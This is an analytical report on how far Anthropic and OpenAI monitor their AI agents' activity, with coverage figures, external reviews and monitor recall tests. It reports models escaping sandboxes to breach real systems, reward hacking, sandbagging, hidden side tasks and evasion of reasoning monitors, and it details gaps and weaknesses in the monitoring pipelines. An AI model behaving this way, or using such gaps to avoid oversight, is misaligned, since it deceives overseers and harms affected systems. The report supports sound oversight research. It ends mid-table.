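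Fifty trajectories is a small number even for a small team. At an hour each, they would take one person slightly more than a working week, so several more reviewers could get through several times as many. Long episodes would take more time, and reviewers need enough expertise to recognise a subtle problem.

Anthropic has already run short of human reviewers in a related area. Its models learn partly by practising in training environments, simulated tasks that are scored automatically. Some environments accidentally reward cheating, so automated monitors flag possible cases and a person decides what to do about each one. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring 2026 the company was building environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more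 than 10 percent of them for cheating opportunities, broken tasks or other faults, and reinstated them only after repairs.

Extra reviewers would not have solved the whole problem, because people sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left faulty environments in training for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. The reviewers were judging environments, not agents' transcripts, but the example shows that a person can read the right material and still dismiss a real problem.

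### How Anthropic widened its coverage

Anthropic's pilot risk report (2025) and its February 2026 report both described automated offline monitoring of Claude Code. They also listed other ways of finding problems, such as staff noticing odd behaviour during ordinary work, checks on proposed code changes, security monitoring and reports from outside users. The April update had a separate section on offline monitoring during training and evaluations. By August the company was setting sampling rates by type of traffic, including traffic that didn't come from its usual coding tools. Monitoring more types of traffic doesn't necessarily mean reading a much larger share of the activity, since a company can add a type and sample only 0.2 percent of its calls.

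Anthropic expanded monitoring again after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. On August 31 it announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use involving its frontier models. The July table therefore probably understates later coverage, but Anthropic did not publish new sampling rates with the announcement, so the amount is unknown. The company was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

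Anthropic acknowledged that its earlier work had neglected evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward. It has since deployed a live classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape it, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company put a similar classifier into higher-risk training environments, with changes meant to avoid teaching models to evade it.

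Anthropic also ran monitors over stored transcripts from its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. It found that models had made use of various configuration mistakes in their sandboxes, the isolated environments in which tests run, but had not compromised any outside system by doing so.

Anthropic plans to go further before its models can greatly speed up AI research. Mowshowitz quotes a commitment to an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company would log all critical AI development activities by both human insiders and AI systems, and use AI to analyse the logs. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic is close to completing this and its other planned safeguards, or that they would be enough.

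### OpenAI's layered system

In March 2026, OpenAI said that less than 0.1 percent of its internal coding traffic went unmonitored. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that reviewed sessions after they ended. The monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking to read agents' tool calls and reasoning, and it sent suspicious cases to people. The figure covers only coding traffic, so it does not show how much OpenAI reviewed in training, evaluations or other agent work.

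OpenAI had a broader system by October 29, 2026, when it published *How we detect frontier model misalignment*. The system has four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response.

OpenAI's layer 0 uses inexpensive classifiers called activation probes, which pass on suspicious traffic and a random 5 percent of the rest. In layer 1, another model reads the conversation and the agent's reasoning. Layer 2 is an investigative agent that reads the full transcript, works out what happened and decides whether a person needs to step in. On sensitive workloads, layer 3 compares the case with network logs, according to Diario TI. These logs separately record which systems the agent contacted, so the investigation doesn't need to rely only on the transcript.

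If the probes miss every case of some kind of failure, and OpenAI samples whole episodes, each case still has a 5 percent chance of reaching the model in layer 1. With 59 such episodes, there would be a 95 percent chance that the model reads at least one. OpenAI can also use the sample to estimate how many failures the probes miss. Three misaligned episodes in a 5 percent sample would suggest about 60 in all the traffic the probes had cleared, although an estimate from three cases would be very rough.

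OpenAI says it monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring also covers internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the claim to all internal deployments that use tools.

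A company can monitor every run without having a model read every transcript. OpenAI's most advanced training runs and its internal coding traffic go directly to layer 1. Elsewhere, a probe may clear an episode without any model reading it. A company could truthfully call that episode monitored, but the probe's check is much shallower than a review of the agent's reasoning and actions.

At OpenAI, alerts can reach human responders at any hour during frontier training, but only during office hours for other workloads. The company has switched off immediate alerts for internal Codex traffic, although that traffic has some of the most complete automated coverage in the company. Diario TI lists false alarms among the limits that OpenAI acknowledges.

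Agents can run around the clock, but a 40-hour working week covers about 24 percent of the hours in a week. If agents trigger alerts evenly over time, roughly three quarters of the alerts come outside working hours. An alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday would wait 63 hours for someone who starts work at 9 a.m. on Monday.

OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face intrusion through its new monitors. Business Today reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. That would be ample time to act if a responder was available, but it could run out over a weekend without one. The test also favoured the monitors, because OpenAI expanded the system after studying this incident.

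### Eligible, monitored and read by a person

METR and Redwood Research examined an earlier version of OpenAI's internal monitoring system between July 21 and August 11. They estimated that only about 75 to 94 percent of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

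Traffic is eligible if the company's rules assign it to a monitor, but sampling or software faults can leave it unread. According to Diario TI, the two reviewers also found that about 10 percent of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. If the same loss had affected all the eligible traffic in METR's estimate, monitors would have read about 68 to 85 percent of the total. OpenAI's March figure of less than 0.1 percent outside monitoring might have been correct for its scope and date, but it would not have shown how much the monitors read that summer.

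David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and found a similar fault. A bug caused the monitoring to miss calls to subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of its task. Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. A policy document would not have revealed either problem, because under the rules the monitors should have received the traffic.

People read agents' work much less often, because they normally see it only if it is flagged and the flag passes the filter. The figures below describe different stages of this process.

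| Company and date | Figure | What it counts | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | More than 99.9% | Internal coding traffic | Within the scope of monitoring |
| OpenAI, up to July 21, 2026 | 75–94% | Traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model | Eligible for monitoring |
| OpenAI, May to July 2026 | Possibly about 10% | Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor | Missed by the monitors |
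| Anthropic, July 15, 2026 | Roughly half | Tokens from agent scaffolds | Received by the monitor that also reads prompts |
| OpenAI, October 29, 2026 | 100% | Reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra | Monitored, in some cases perhaps only by probes |
| Anthropic, July 15, 2026 | About 50 a week | Trajectories | Read by people |

OpenAI's full coverage of evaluations and Anthropic's 0.2 percent sample of some traffic should not be used to rank the two companies. The figures are three and a half months apart, and Anthropic expanded its monitoring in between. Their denominators also differ, since OpenAI counts runs of its most capable models and Anthropic counts calls of a particular type.

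Even if two companies' coverage figures use the same date and denominator, the company with higher coverage might notice fewer failures. A monitor that checks every episode but detects only 20 percent of misaligned ones will flag 20 of every 100 misaligned episodes. One that checks a random quarter of episodes and detects 90 percent of the misaligned ones in that sample will flag an average of 22.5.

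The agents' work may also differ between companies. OpenAI cautions that monitoring results are hard to compare across its own models because users, tasks and settings change, and that its internal use reflects how its researchers work. Comparing two companies is harder still, because they also use different tools and define misconduct differently.

METR's estimate of the ineligible share also has a wide range, from 6 to 25 percent. The reviewers had access to OpenAI's internal code and documents and some of its technical staff, so a reader with only the company's public statements would probably be much less certain.

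### What outsiders can judge

GovAI concludes that the companies haven't published enough for outsiders to assess the overall effectiveness of either one's offline monitoring. It criticises OpenAI for relying on a comparison with its own employees. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but employees may catch only obvious cases. If ten of 100 misaligned episodes were obvious and employees caught only those, a monitor could flag everything the employees flagged and still miss 90 percent of the failures.

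The first of GovAI's five recommendations to companies is to report the fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment. Anthropic's sampling rates provide much of this information, but readers still need to know how much traffic each rate applies to. OpenAI names the workloads it covers, but readers also need to know how much of each workload goes beyond the probes.

The second is to report the fraction of synthetic attacks that get through the whole pipeline to human review. Anthropic's August report shows some of the losses at the second stage, as Mowshowitz notes, so a reader can work out part of the answer. The third is to report how many attacks reviewers escalate, out of those that reach them. To measure this, a company has to test its reviewers as well as its software, ideally without telling them which transcripts are planted.

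Together these three figures would let outsiders estimate p, the chance that somebody notices a given misaligned episode, if the company measures coverage in episodes. The estimate also depends on how realistic the planted attacks are, so GovAI's fifth recommendation is to make them resemble attacks a misaligned agent might carry out.

The fourth recommendation is to report the time between an attack and its detection. OpenAI has given times for particular incidents, and Anthropic has said that people almost always review a transcript within a week of its creation. Neither disclosure shows how delays are distributed. An average could hide that only some workloads have responders at night.

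Companies could make their monitoring easier to judge by publishing more numbers or by letting outsiders inspect it. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), part of a series from the research organisation Apollo Research, proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims. The first claim is that monitors cover all internal deployment contexts. To test it, evaluators would have to look for agents missing from the company's own list of surfaces. A sampling rate can't reveal those agents, because the company leaves their work out of the total when calculating the rate. Evaluators would also check whether the monitors can detect an agent operating without authorisation and whether the monitors are trustworthy.

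Outside reviewers have so far worked under tight restrictions. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though the METR reviewers report that it made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. According to Diario TI, they considered the risk low mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, and less because of the safeguards. The reviewers pointed to areas with reduced coverage and to human review that happened days later.

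The OpenAI review gave reviewers deeper access but let them disclose less. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that stayed on the premises. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers had no right to disclose those redactions independently. OpenAI later said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

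### Why the companies withhold details

In its April update, Anthropic cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of misuse as its reasons for redacting some passages. It left specific monitoring weaknesses out of the public version of its August report so that future models could not learn about them from training data or find them through online search.

There is some evidence that this secrecy is useful. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 and a more capable internal model to guess the most important weaknesses in its monitoring, and neither mentioned the ones the company was most concerned about. Publishing those weaknesses might therefore give models new information. However, a model could have recognised a weakness and left it out of its answer.

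The Straits Times reports that AI companies also worry that outside evaluators working within them could take proprietary information to competitors. This is a reason to control who sees a company's code, but a much weaker reason to withhold an overall detection rate, which would reveal little about how the company builds its models.

Some of the disclosures GovAI recommends would reveal more to an agent than others. Coverage by deployment type might show an agent where monitoring is thin, and Anthropic has accepted some of that risk by publishing coverage rates as low as 0.02 percent. An agent would learn much less about where to act from the share of planted attacks that reach reviewers or the share that reviewers escalate. A company could publish both as combined figures for all its surfaces and keep the weaknesses of each surface secret.

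## How much is reviewed when customers run the agents

When an AI company's own staff run an agent, the company can store the whole transcript and decide how much of it to monitor. When customers run agents, the records are more scattered. The model's developer receives the text that goes into and out of the model, and a business that builds a product on the model may keep its own logs. The user sees some of the agent's steps, while outsiders, such as the recipient of an email the agent sent, see only the result. Any of them could notice a failure that the others miss, but there are few figures on how often this happens.

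### Checks for misuse and for misalignment

Developers check customers' traffic for misuse, meaning attempts by people to do harm with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes these checks for a model released in September. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model works out what kind of threat the response poses, if any, and blocks the response if the risk is high. If an agent deleted a customer's sales records while tidying a spreadsheet, the second model would probably never read the conversation, because it concerns neither topic.

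OpenAI therefore added a separate misalignment monitor for customers' use of Astra, modelled on its internal one. The monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is exceeding the user's instructions, for instance by transferring sensitive data without permission. It runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each action in advance, so some harm may occur before it stops an episode. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), people using ChatGPT or Codex may then be able to review the action and continue, while a task run elsewhere, such as through the API, stops.

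OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this monitoring applies whenever customers use Astra with tools, but the system card describes narrower coverage. According to the card, the monitor covers Codex, ChatGPT and one programming interface, the Responses API, but not another, Chat Completions. OpenAI excludes Chat Completions because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time there, though this reason doesn't seem to account for agents that use tools without reasoning. Some requests to the Responses API also don't identify the conversation they belong to. The monitor checks each of these separately and can send an alert, but it can't join them into an episode or pause the agent. If one request reads a file of passwords and a later one uploads a file to an outside server, each might look harmless on its own.

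OpenAI doesn't say what share of its customers' agent traffic goes through the monitored surfaces, and the commitment applies to Astra, not to every model customers can use.

Anthropic's main live check on customers' agents is the auto mode classifier in Claude Code, which tries to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from August 14 new sessions on individual and team plans would use auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. Auto mode remained optional at first for large organisations and API customers.

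Anthropic also examines some customer sessions afterward. For the same announcement, it used a model to re-grade sessions from May and June that its safety pipeline had flagged, scoring how much harm each involved and how explicitly the user had asked for it. All the sessions came from accounts that had opted in to having their data used for training and analysis. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions the pipeline checks, and its customer data policies don't include sampling rates like those it publishes for internal traffic.

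Staff at Anthropic investigate misuse, and *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) presents cases from December 2025 to August 2026. But those investigations concern people who abused the models, so they provide little evidence about whether staff would notice an agent acting against its own user.

### How a single failure disappears from usage summaries

Developers also study customers' use in aggregate, without reading individual conversations. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a privacy-preserving tool for this. The part of the study that covered Anthropic's public API worked as follows:

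1. Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls.
2. Claude read each call along with the conversation that led up to it, then scored the action's risk and the agent's autonomy from 1 to 10. It also judged whether a person was involved.
3. The system grouped similar actions into clusters, such as "Retrieve and display patient medical records for requesting users".
4. It calculated the average scores for each cluster.
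5. It dropped clusters that contained too few distinct tool calls or too few customers.

The researchers worked with the clusters that remained, because privacy rules prevented them from inspecting the underlying data.

If an agent sends one patient's records to the wrong person, the sample may not include that call. If it does, Claude might give the call a risk score of 9. The medical records cluster had an average risk of 4.4, so if it contained 1,000 calls, this one would raise the average by less than 0.005. If the call was so unusual that it ended up in a tiny cluster of its own, the last step, which protects individual customers' privacy, would remove that cluster and hide the failure.

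Summaries are better for finding problems that many customers share, but only if someone asks the right question. In the study, an estimated 0.8 percent of tool calls were irreversible, or about 8,000 calls in the sample. That figure doesn't show how many of these calls the users wanted.

Even a cluster that survives can be hard to interpret. In one of the riskiest in the study, agents built back doors, disguised as ordinary software features, to steal access keys. Anthropic believes many such clusters came from security tests, but it could not tell which actions were real. It also could not reliably link separate API requests into sessions, so it couldn't follow what an agent did next.

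### What zero data retention removes from view

Some businesses have contracts for zero data retention, under which the developer processes their prompts and the model's responses but doesn't store them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that its staff can't review this content and that its existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction separately. A live monitor can still stop an agent, but nobody at OpenAI can read the transcript afterward to check whether the monitor was right. If the company later learns of a new kind of failure, it has no stored transcripts to search.

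Stored transcripts let a company look for misuse that its monitoring missed. According to the ai.rud.is commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, contractors who give feedback on Anthropic's models used them for eleven months without the classifiers that normally block biological misuse. The setting responsible also stopped the system from recording flags. The gap affected about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts it had kept, which it could not have done with zero retention, and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

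Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required data retention for its most capable models, which it calls covered models. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that Anthropic keeps prompts and responses for 30 days to catch attacks spread across many requests, like the campaigns described earlier. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. The attack stands out when those requests are seen together, even though a single one may not. Consumer plans didn't change, since Anthropic already stored their data.

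Anthropic's examples are all of misuse, but the argument also applies to misalignment. OpenAI's example is an agent that keeps working after its user tells it to stop. A monitor that receives only one of the later actions, and not the order to stop, has no basis for flagging that action.

Most retained conversations are never read by a person. By default, no Anthropic employee can read them. Automated systems assess them, and a small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for instance, those systems have flagged it. If nothing flags a misaligned episode, the record is normally deleted after 30 days, but some failures take much longer to surface. Anthropic discovered the January intrusion in August. Under a 30-day limit, its transcript would have been deleted about six months earlier.

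Many regulated businesses found even 30 days of data retention hard to accept. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, in August. Anthropic followed in September with a similar scheme, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Both schemes let automated systems look for patterns across requests while the customer controls access to the content.

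| Arrangement | Where the content stays | Who can read flagged content | What the developer's staff learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard terms for covered models | With Anthropic or a cloud provider, for at least 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers | What happened, if they open the conversation |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | In the customer's own cloud account | The customer's staff | No review by Anthropic staff required |
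| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | On the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under the customer's encryption keys | The customer's staff | The type and severity of the alert |
| Zero retention without either scheme | Only in any logs the customer keeps | The customer's staff, if it kept logs | Results of automated checks on single interactions |

OpenAI could count alerts by type and might notice the same problem at a hundred companies, even though it couldn't read the transcripts. Anthropic says its flags go directly to the customer, and its announcement doesn't mention a central count. The signals it lists are signs of misuse, such as stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, although the announcement also names "autonomous misbehavior" as a danger of more capable models.

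The terms are still changing. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists models up to November 2026, offers eligible customers temporary zero retention for the Fable models while the new scheme rolls out. OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention.

### What businesses see

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers have to staff the alert queue under Anthropic's new scheme. OpenAI also lets business customers receive automatic alerts about possible misalignment across Codex, ChatGPT and the API. In its description of the feature, OpenAI doesn't say how many customers have switched the alerts on, or how many have someone to read them.

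A customer's staff know things the developer doesn't, such as whether the agent had permission to change a certain database, but they see far fewer episodes. Suppose one episode in 100,000 is misaligned, as in the hypothetical deployment described earlier, and each business runs 20,000 episodes a year. Each business would average one misaligned episode every five years. The deployment's 100 misaligned episodes a week would fall on about 100 different businesses, and each could reasonably treat its case as a one-off.

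The customers that Anthropic presents as examples seem to review mainly finished work. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, agents run overnight and return proposed code changes for engineers to review in the morning. Engineers at Adobe also review finished changes. Such reviews are better at catching bad code than at catching bad conduct by the agents that wrote it.

Reviews of finished work can also become less careful. The essay *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes the study *Habituation at the Gate*, which analysed more than 11,000 reviews of code written by AI agents. As use continued, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. Better code could explain part of the change, so these figures alone don't prove that reviewers had stopped checking the code.

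Surveys of practitioners give only a general picture. Anthropic's autonomy study cites a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, which found that agents in production tend to be simple and supervised by people. "Supervised" could mean that someone approves every action or only checks the result, so we can't tell from this finding what share of businesses read their agents' transcripts, or even keep them.

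### What users approve without looking

The user is often the only person who could stop an agent's action before it happens. In Claude Code, users approve 97 percent of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's August figures. A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, and these users are willing to refuse, since they reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

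To test people's attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. They caught about 17 percent of these commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

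Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked just six that auto mode allowed, so using both checks together would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6 percent. Both missed the remaining 110 commands.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they may have been less careful than developers whose own projects are at risk. Anthropic also published the results to justify making auto mode the default. Still, real users would have to be several times more attentive than the testers to match the classifier.

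Many users don't see the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

Users can also watch the agent and interrupt it. The autonomy study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20 percent of the time, compared with over 40 percent for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns versus 5 percent for new users (a turn is a stretch of work between a user's messages). Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent and step in when needed.

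That may be right, but the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent) and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). Someone who notices that an agent is stuck may not notice that it is misbehaving. It is also much easier to watch the median turn, which lasted about 45 seconds, than the longest 0.1 percent of turns, which ran for more than 45 minutes by January 2026.

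For agents that customers build on the API, Anthropic estimated that 73 percent of tool calls had a person involved in some way. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for the most complex. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. But customers may review the work later, in ways Anthropic can't observe.

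Auto mode reduces the need for users to pay attention, but it may also leave them knowing less about what their agents attempt. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually finds another way to proceed or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so a user could finish a session without realising that the agent had tried to do something destructive. These blocks are a useful record of failures that were stopped, if somebody collects and reads them. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May included at least one block.

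Users may also become less alert once they trust the classifier. The essay on rubber-stamping cites a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues in which an automated aid sometimes failed to warn of a problem. People with the aid missed 41 percent of these problems, compared with 3 percent for people without it.

### People affected by an agent

An agent may harm someone who is neither its user nor a customer. Somebody who receives a misleading email from an agent, or whose website an agent has tampered with, sees the effect but not the transcript. They may not know that an agent was responsible, or which company made its model. Anthropic lists reporting mechanisms for external users among its safeguards, but a person who has never used Claude would first have to trace the harm to it. They may not notice some harms at all, such as an agent quietly copying their private data. Nobody knows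 what share of failures such people report, because nobody has a count of the unreported ones.

### Models with downloadable weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's output. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model themselves. The prompts, reasoning and tool calls stay on the user's machines, so the developer has no transcripts to review. The developer also can't pause an agent or add a new safeguard to copies already downloaded. Users can retrain their copies, so the developer may not know how those models behave.

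A cloud company that rents such a model to a customer could monitor the traffic, but it is not obliged to share what it finds with the developer. Otherwise the developer depends on users who choose to report a problem or publish a transcript.

The developer's coverage is zero on copies that people run themselves. Nobody can count the episodes on private machines, so nobody can calculate a reliable coverage figure for AI agents as a whole. Download counts are a poor substitute because one copy may sit unused while another runs thousands of agents.

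## What monitors catch and miss in the transcripts they read

A monitor can read a transcript and still fail to detect what went wrong in it. Researchers test monitors on transcripts in which any failures are already known. Getting these transcripts is the hard part, because a failure that nobody has noticed can't go into a test. Researchers have labelled old transcripts by hand, planted artificial failures, replayed recordings of real incidents, and compared monitors' flags with employees' complaints.

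### Transcripts labelled by hand

METR published a set of labelled agent transcripts called MALT in October 2025, because it was using AI monitors in its own evaluations and had no reliable way to check them. MALT contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on software and research tasks. METR's staff and contractors read 2,690 of these and found that 1,676 contained behaviour that could distort an evaluation. Most of it was reward hacking (getting a good score in a way the task's designer didn't intend) or sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than the model could). In one case of reward hacking, an agent asked to speed up a training script linked to an existing model instead of training one.

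METR had several models rate how suspicious the transcripts were. For reward hacking, the best monitor rated a randomly chosen bad transcript as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one 96 percent of the time. For sandbagging, the figure was 91 percent. Random guessing would score 50 percent. When METR set the threshold so that monitors flagged 5 percent of harmless transcripts, the best monitors caught 80 to 90 percent of the bad ones.

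At Anthropic's estimated volume, a 5 percent false positive rate would produce 2.5 to 5 million false flags a week, compared with the roughly 100,000 flags of all kinds the company gets now. METR says monitors still have much room for improvement when only very few false positives are acceptable. MALT is also too small to measure performance at such low rates, because it has 1,014 harmless transcripts that people have checked, and a 0.1 percent false positive rate would mean about one wrongly flagged transcript.

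Only about 170 of the bad transcripts show a model misbehaving without METR telling it to. METR found these by looking for abnormal scores, searching for words such as "cheating", and using models to pick out likely cases. Misbehavior that didn't affect the agent's score or involve a telltale word was less likely to be included. METR estimates that 6 percent of the 8,229 transcripts it presumed harmless without reading are mislabeled. That would be about 490 transcripts, nearly three times the number of unprompted failures it found. The monitors' high scores therefore apply to failures that simpler methods had already found.

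In a later prototype test called SHUSHCAST, METR gave agents a main task and a hidden side task and told the monitor only about the main one. The side tasks ranged from counting the fruits in a list to installing software with a serious security flaw. The false positive rate was again 5 percent. Among runs in which GPT-5 completed the side task, monitors caught an average of 80 percent if they could read its reasoning and 52 percent if they couldn't. The tasks differed from MALT's, so the two tests can't show whether monitors were getting better or worse.

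More capable monitors caught more side tasks, and more capable agents completed more of them undetected. A recall figure can therefore go out of date when a company deploys a stronger agent and keeps its old monitor. Diario TI reports that Anthropic's monitors are weaker models than the ones they watch. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that in some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

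In many of the misses in SHUSHCAST, the monitor correctly described the agent's odd behaviour but judged it harmless. GPT-4o, for instance, identified that an agent had downloaded and run a tool that searches a computer for security weaknesses, but concluded that the tool might be part of the agent's main task, which was to get a secret out of another model. Similarly, when the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode missed a dangerous action, it had usually identified the danger but concluded that the user had allowed it. In cases like these, reading more of the transcript would help only if it clarified what the task justified.

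### Planted transcripts

Testers can trace a planted failure through the pipeline to see whether the monitor missed it, the filter dropped it or a reviewer dismissed it.

The 185-fold cut in false positives that Mowshowitz noted comes from Anthropic's stage-by-stage tests for its August risk report. In the two cases where the filter also removed most of the true flags, the monitor's recall alone would overstate how many attacks reach a person. If a monitor flags 90 percent of planted attacks and the filter keeps 40 percent of those, only 36 percent of the attacks reach a person.

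Such a filter can still be worth using unless most of the failures it wrongly discards are of one kind, and there is some reason to suspect that they are. Anthropic says the pipeline is meant primarily to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also unusually reckless actions. The mass deletions that the filter discarded in April were reckless or careless, and nothing suggests they were sabotage. If a filter kept nearly all planted sabotage but discarded most planted recklessness, its average score would depend on how much of each the testers had planted.

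Anthropic's April test was too small to show precisely how often the filter keeps transcripts it should keep. The filter kept four of five planted transcripts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28 to over 99 percent. Planting a few hundred transcripts, divided among kinds of failure, would give a useful estimate for each kind.

Planted failures may also be easier to recognise than real ones. Testers usually create them by telling a model to misbehave, and the model often mentions this in its reasoning. For MALT's sandbagging examples, METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, then had another model delete any mention of the instruction. One edited transcript still shows the agent writing that it wanted to sabotage the task and then planning a deliberate mistake in its code. METR warns that its prompted examples are often obvious and that some sandbagging probably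 can't be detected from transcripts at all. It found no unprompted sandbagging when it searched its existing runs, so it had no real cases to compare with the planted ones.

Testers can make the failures subtler, but then a low score is hard to interpret. When the strongest monitors failed in SHUSHCAST, the transcript often contained so little evidence that METR expected people to struggle too. A monitor's recall on planted cases therefore depends heavily on how difficult the testers make them. This is a reason to have someone outside the company choose the cases, or at least for the company to publish examples with the score.

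The model that produces the planted transcripts may also behave differently in a test than in real use. *How we measure alignment* describes an OpenAI study in which models that often thought about what an evaluation was looking for respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI had expected the opposite, because people usually assume that a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested. OpenAI also warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A company that reuses the same planted transcripts for years may end up measuring how well its monitor recognises the habits of models it no longer runs.

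### Replays of real incidents

Replays avoid the problem of realism by using real failures. A company runs its current monitors on the transcripts of a past incident and records when they would have sent an alert.

OpenAI replayed its July incident through its current monitors and got the alert mentioned earlier, about 30 minutes after the escape, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The real incident triggered no such alert because OpenAI hadn't switched on its misalignment monitors for those evaluations, according to Diario TI, so the original failure was one of coverage. The replay suggests that the current monitors would detect the behaviour if they received the transcripts, but OpenAI ran the test itself and nobody has published an independent check.

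The monitor's developers had already seen the incidents in this replay, so a harder test would use ones they had not seen. It would also need to include ordinary traffic, because a monitor that raised an alarm every half hour regardless of what the agents did would have passed this replay too.

The monitor may have spent part of the 30 minutes waiting for the text. NDTV Profit reports that in OpenAI's most advanced training runs and internal coding traffic, the monitor checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. An agent can work for a long time between these points, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. If the replay followed a similar schedule, the alert could have been late even if the monitor detected the escape as soon as it received the text.

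In September, OpenAI's monitor caught a model in training that had reached the internet. This is better evidence than the replay because the monitor was already running when it happened. Diario TI reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its frontier models while it strengthened their isolation. But one catch isn't enough to calculate the monitor's recall, because nobody knows how many similar events it missed.

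In September, Anthropic published a replay with less favorable results, in which it ran several safeguards over the transcripts of three incidents where Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

The live monitors that Anthropic had recently built to detect sandbox escapes caught the behaviour reliably, though this result, like OpenAI's, benefits from hindsight. The safeguards that Anthropic hadn't designed for these incidents did less well. One apparent exception was the classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for hacking, which would have blocked all three attacks within the first 7,000 tokens. But they probably reacted to the instructions, which described a hacking exercise, before the agent had done anything wrong. Even when Anthropic scored only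 the agents' actions, the classifiers flagged over 40 percent of turns in each transcript, including many from before the agent reached the internet. They would presumably have blocked an agent that behaved well in the same exercise, and Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag so much.

The table gives the results for auto mode and for the offline monitor together with its second-stage filter.

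| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Offline monitor with the agent's reasoning | Offline monitor without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% |
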